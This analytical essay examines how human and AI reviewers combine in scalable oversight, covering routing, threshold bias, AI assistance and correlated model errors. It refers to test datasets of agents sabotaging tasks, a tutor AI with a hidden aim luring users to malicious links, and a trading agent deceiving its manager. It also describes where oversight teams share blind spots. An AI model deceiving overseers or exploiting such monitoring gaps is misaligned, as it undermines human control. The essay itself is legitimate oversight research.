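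The result is slightly better when all 3,163 test items are pooled. Choosing the answer from whichever side's answers agreed more with one another was right on 67.9% of items, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet. Almost all of the gain came from two datasets of factual questions. On the datasets about deception and unsafe plans, this simple rule gained only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

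Routing probably worked better in fact-checking because the AI's confidence was a good indicator of when it was wrong. On the deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Recalibration can't fix this because it can only lower the AI's confidence across the board, without identifying which answers are wrong.

Shi and colleagues had the same problem with plans for a household robot. On each of 39 unsafe tasks that people correctly refused, Sonnet said to go ahead in all five of its answers, so the routing rule kept Sonnet's answer.

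### The direction of disagreements

If the reviewers have opposite biases, this should show in which of them objects when they disagree. In one dataset that Shi and colleagues used, reviewers decide whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. In part of another, they judge whether a trading agent is deceiving its manager about using insider tips. The table regroups the published counts by who objected. The robot counts leave out long, multi-stage tasks.

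| Task | AI | Only people objected | Only the AI objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63 (right on 48) | 3 (right on 2) |
| Household robot | Gemini 3 Flash | 34 (right on 20) | 21 (right on 8) |
| Insider trading | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 (right on 0) | 35 (right on 4) |
| Insider trading | Gemini 3 Flash | 3 (right on 0) | 25 (right on 4) |

People and Sonnet erred in opposite directions on both tasks, but the directions switched between them. On the robot tasks, Sonnet accepted 48 unsafe requests that people refused, while people refused 15 safe ones that Sonnet accepted. On the insider-trading reports, Sonnet was too strict and flagged 31 honest reports that people passed. Making Sonnet stricter would therefore improve its judgments on the robot tasks but worsen them on the reports. The pattern also depends on the model, since Gemini was sometimes stricter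 than people on the robot tasks and sometimes more lenient.

Different thresholds would produce this kind of one-sided disagreement. If two reviewers were equally suspicious of every item but one needed less suspicion to object, only that reviewer would ever object alone. In the robot comparison with Sonnet, people made 63 of the 66 lone objections. Telling Sonnet to refuse more readily might therefore have caught many of the 48 unsafe requests without a person, though Sonnet would also have refused more safe ones.

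That adjustment may be hard to make. When all five of Sonnet's answers agree, moving the threshold for the count does not change the verdict. The developer would have to change Sonnet's instructions, or find a finer measure of its suspicion, and then test the new version against people. Until someone does this, the 48 catches show that people were useful partners for Sonnet as it stood, but not that people had information Sonnet could not have used.

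On quiz questions about different cultures, a simple correction might replace part of the human contribution. Each question offers several answers, and reviewers mark each one true or false. Although 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one true answer, Sonnet often marked more than one as true. When it did, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one as true, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20.

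Those 96 items make up nearly a fifth of Sonnet's total opportunity in the study. Anyone with the answers to past questions could have noticed the excess and told Sonnet to choose its single most likely answer. Sonnet would still have made some mistakes, but Sonnet with that instruction is the fairer standard for judging what people add.

A human and an AI reviewer can also both be too lenient. Xu and colleagues used 106 transcripts of agents that might have sabotaged a task, and labelled 71 of them as sabotage. A reviewer who called every transcript suspicious would have been right about 67% of the time. GPT-5-mini was right on 57.8% of the test items, and the human raters on 42.2%. Unless the raters were worse than chance at telling sabotage from other behavior, they caught at most about a quarter of the sabotage. Becoming more suspicious would have helped them more than consulting GPT-5-mini.

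(The labels are imperfect, because they record whether the sabotage succeeded. An agent that tried and failed counts as innocent, even though a careful reviewer would find it suspicious.)

People and models also seem to notice different things. In transcripts of an AI tutor with a hidden aim, Xu and colleagues found that people caught attempts to coax personal information out of the user, while GPT-5-mini caught technical threats such as suspicious links. If such patterns were stable, a router could assign items to people or the AI by topic instead of by the AI's confidence. Shi and colleagues tried this by giving a language model routing instructions based on the earlier findings. The resulting judgments were about one point less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that could be due to chance, and they concluded that the patterns had not carried over to their tasks.

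### Verdicts given with AI help

An AI assistant can make a person more accurate but less useful as a second reviewer if the person copies its mistakes along with its correct answers. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on the 280 sentences for which their AI had the lowest confidence. The results are for individual raters, and the 45% is derived from the other published figures.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
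|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdicts mostly made them agree with it. They scored about 15 points higher when it was right and about 16 points lower when it was wrong, so overall they did only slightly better. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, so people seem to have used them as information. Giving people opposing arguments from the AI neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because this version was twice as long as any other and people ignored it.

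Routing the low-confidence sentences to raters who had the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, two points higher than with unaided raters. But the same pool of raters had been practising in the meantime. In a later round, routing to practised raters without aid reached 90.3%, so practice may explain about half of that gain. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing verdicts with the AI's confidence made the raters less accurate.

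Xu and colleagues took items on which GPT-5-mini was unsure and showed raters its two most likely answers with brief explanations. The raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on items the AI had got right. On items it had got wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3% to 24.6%, a change that could easily be due to chance, and they adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time.

They also tried having the AI break each item into smaller tasks and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, but it failed on every deception transcript in the test. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussing gardening tried to get its user to click on a malicious link. The checking AI split the conversation into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, none of which addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

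Shi and colleagues found a larger loss. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time, but committees shown three candidate answers from Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time. When Gemini was wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% if Gemini had divided the task into steps and filled in most of the answers. Committees became more accurate where the AI was right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% unaided to 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's.

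An operator who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the loss of independent corrections, which cuts the perfect router's accuracy from 78.0% to about 72% for Sonnet and from 76.6% to about 71% for Gemini. Some of the loss may come from an unequal comparison. On the factual datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped people, so some of their help was poor.

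On detailed unsafe plans for the robot, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. This looks like a shift in the raters' threshold for rejecting plans. In signal detection terms, raters whose ability stayed the same would catch 81.2% instead of 89.7% if they needed about 0.4 standard deviations more suspicion before rejecting a plan. If they had been accepting 80% of safe plans, that shift alone would raise their acceptance rate for safe plans to about 89%. A smaller rise would mean they had also become worse at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

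The help may not have caused the shift in the threshold. The researchers did not assign raters to the conditions at random, and only 11 people rated the robot plans without help, compared with 21 who had Sonnet's help and 43 who had Gemini's. A few unusually strict people among the 11 could account for much of the difference. A cheap randomised test would settle whether the help was the cause, particularly if researchers reported accuracy on safe and unsafe plans separately.

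### Code reviewers and AI critics

Code review is an earlier case of opposed errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI language model that comments on bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs so that the faults would be known. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent around 50 minutes reviewing each example and missed many of the bugs that CriticGPT caught. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist and raised trivial complaints.

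Contractors in the human-AI teams started with CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted some but less often added their own. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

The contractors may have added information, or they may only have raised CriticGPT's threshold for reporting a problem. CriticGPT has a setting that makes its critiques longer or shorter, which has much the same effect as changing the threshold. McAleese and colleagues report that the teams did better than CriticGPT could alone by using this setting to trade thoroughness against invented or trivial problems. This comparison is close to a recalibrated-member test for reviewers, and the teams passed it. Apparently, the contractors could tell some real bugs from invented ones when CriticGPT could not.

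Jain and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both describe the result less favourably, saying that the team failed to outperform the AI alone. That is fair if the only aim is to catch bugs, but it leaves out the time programmers waste on bugs that don't exist. One reason for caution is that the people who judged whether a bug was real came from the same pool as the reviewers, so a false claim that fooled a reviewer could also have fooled a judge.

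### Pairing an AI with a second AI

A second AI model costs less than a person, so a person needs to contribute something the second model would not. In the data from Shi and colleagues, people's correctness had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A perfect router would reach 78% or 79% accuracy with a person and a model, and 74.9% with the two models. These correlations measure whether reviewers fail on the same items, not whether they err in the same direction. Random answers would have zero correlation with any reviewer's, so the lower correlation for people may partly reflect noisier answers.

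Other strong evidence shows that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer and that more accurate models make more similar errors. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

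The Colombian study also reports that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, and infers that the group as a whole "knows" the answers. This doesn't follow, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two reviewers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p and q, and r is the correlation between these mistakes, then

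shared error = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

A more accurate second reviewer may help more than one whose mistakes differ more from the first's. Suppose two reviewers each accept 20% of false claims, and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3. Both will accept the same false claim 8.8% of the time, compared with 4% if their mistakes were unrelated. Replacing one reviewer with an equally accurate one whose mistakes are half as correlated with the other's lowers this to 6.4%. Replacing one with a reviewer who accepts only 10% of false claims lowers it to 5.6%, even if the correlation stays at 0.3.

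The researchers saw this with 15 models whose weights are public. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. When they used another method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairing across families slightly increased shared error.

Many of the models were also biased towards answering "yes". In just over half the pairs, the two models' rates of accepting false claims added up to more than 100%, so they were bound to accept some of the same false claims. Unlike pairing the models, recalibrating them could correct this bias.

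Gorbett and colleagues propose a check for shared errors that needs no answer key. For example, they ask both models whether 61 is larger than 72, and then separately whether it is smaller. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share an error, because the two claims contradict each other. The check misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers adjusted for the models' bias towards answering "yes", the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

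### Consequences for scalable oversight

Offsetting is as fragile in oversight as in forecasting, since a new model, task or group of raters can change either reviewer's threshold. Routing cut-offs need rechecking too, but recalibration takes less work to maintain. When a new model replaces an old one, the operator can test its threshold on items with known answers without asking people to rate them again, whereas rebalancing the team requires verdicts from both reviewers on the same items.

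Training a system on the team's verdicts is riskier than using them to measure it, because training rewards faults that both reviewers miss. This happens even if the team flags the right share of items overall. In the data from Shi and colleagues, people and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, and on about 28% when people had seen Sonnet's candidate answers.

Training on one reviewer's verdicts would initially reward more mistakes than training on the team's, since Sonnet alone was wrong on about 35% of items and people alone on 37.5%. But a system in training adapts to its rewards, so the faults that both reviewers miss could become more common over time. None of the three studies trained a system on its team's verdicts, so the size of this effect is unknown. A developer could watch for it by having experts regularly check a random sample of the items that both reviewers approved.

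The results also count against replacing people as soon as an AI becomes more accurate on average. Jain's raters were seven points less accurate than the AI overall but almost 11 points more accurate where it was unsure. Human committees corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets that Shi and colleagues used, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. Such corrections are useful only if the team can identify them. Only the fact-checking study clearly showed a way to do this, using a 2024 AI whose confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong. For other tasks, the case for keeping people depends on finding a comparable signal, or on using them where missing a fault is far worse than raising a false alarm.

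As with hybrid crowds, it would be sensible to collect people's verdicts before showing them any AI help. The main objection is cost. AI help can also be valuable. On questions about when people should treat groups differently, it raised committees' accuracy by more than 30 points, though on the test questions the committees still did no better than the AI helping them.

Asking the rater twice would preserve both benefits. The rater would first judge the item unaided, then see quoted evidence without the AI's conclusion and could revise. The operator would keep both answers and could limit the extra work to a random sample plus the items the router sends to people. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether asking for a human judgment first helps, but none of the three studies tried it. People might stick to their first answer, so a test should measure how often they accept a correction when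 they are wrong and how often they resist the AI when they are right.
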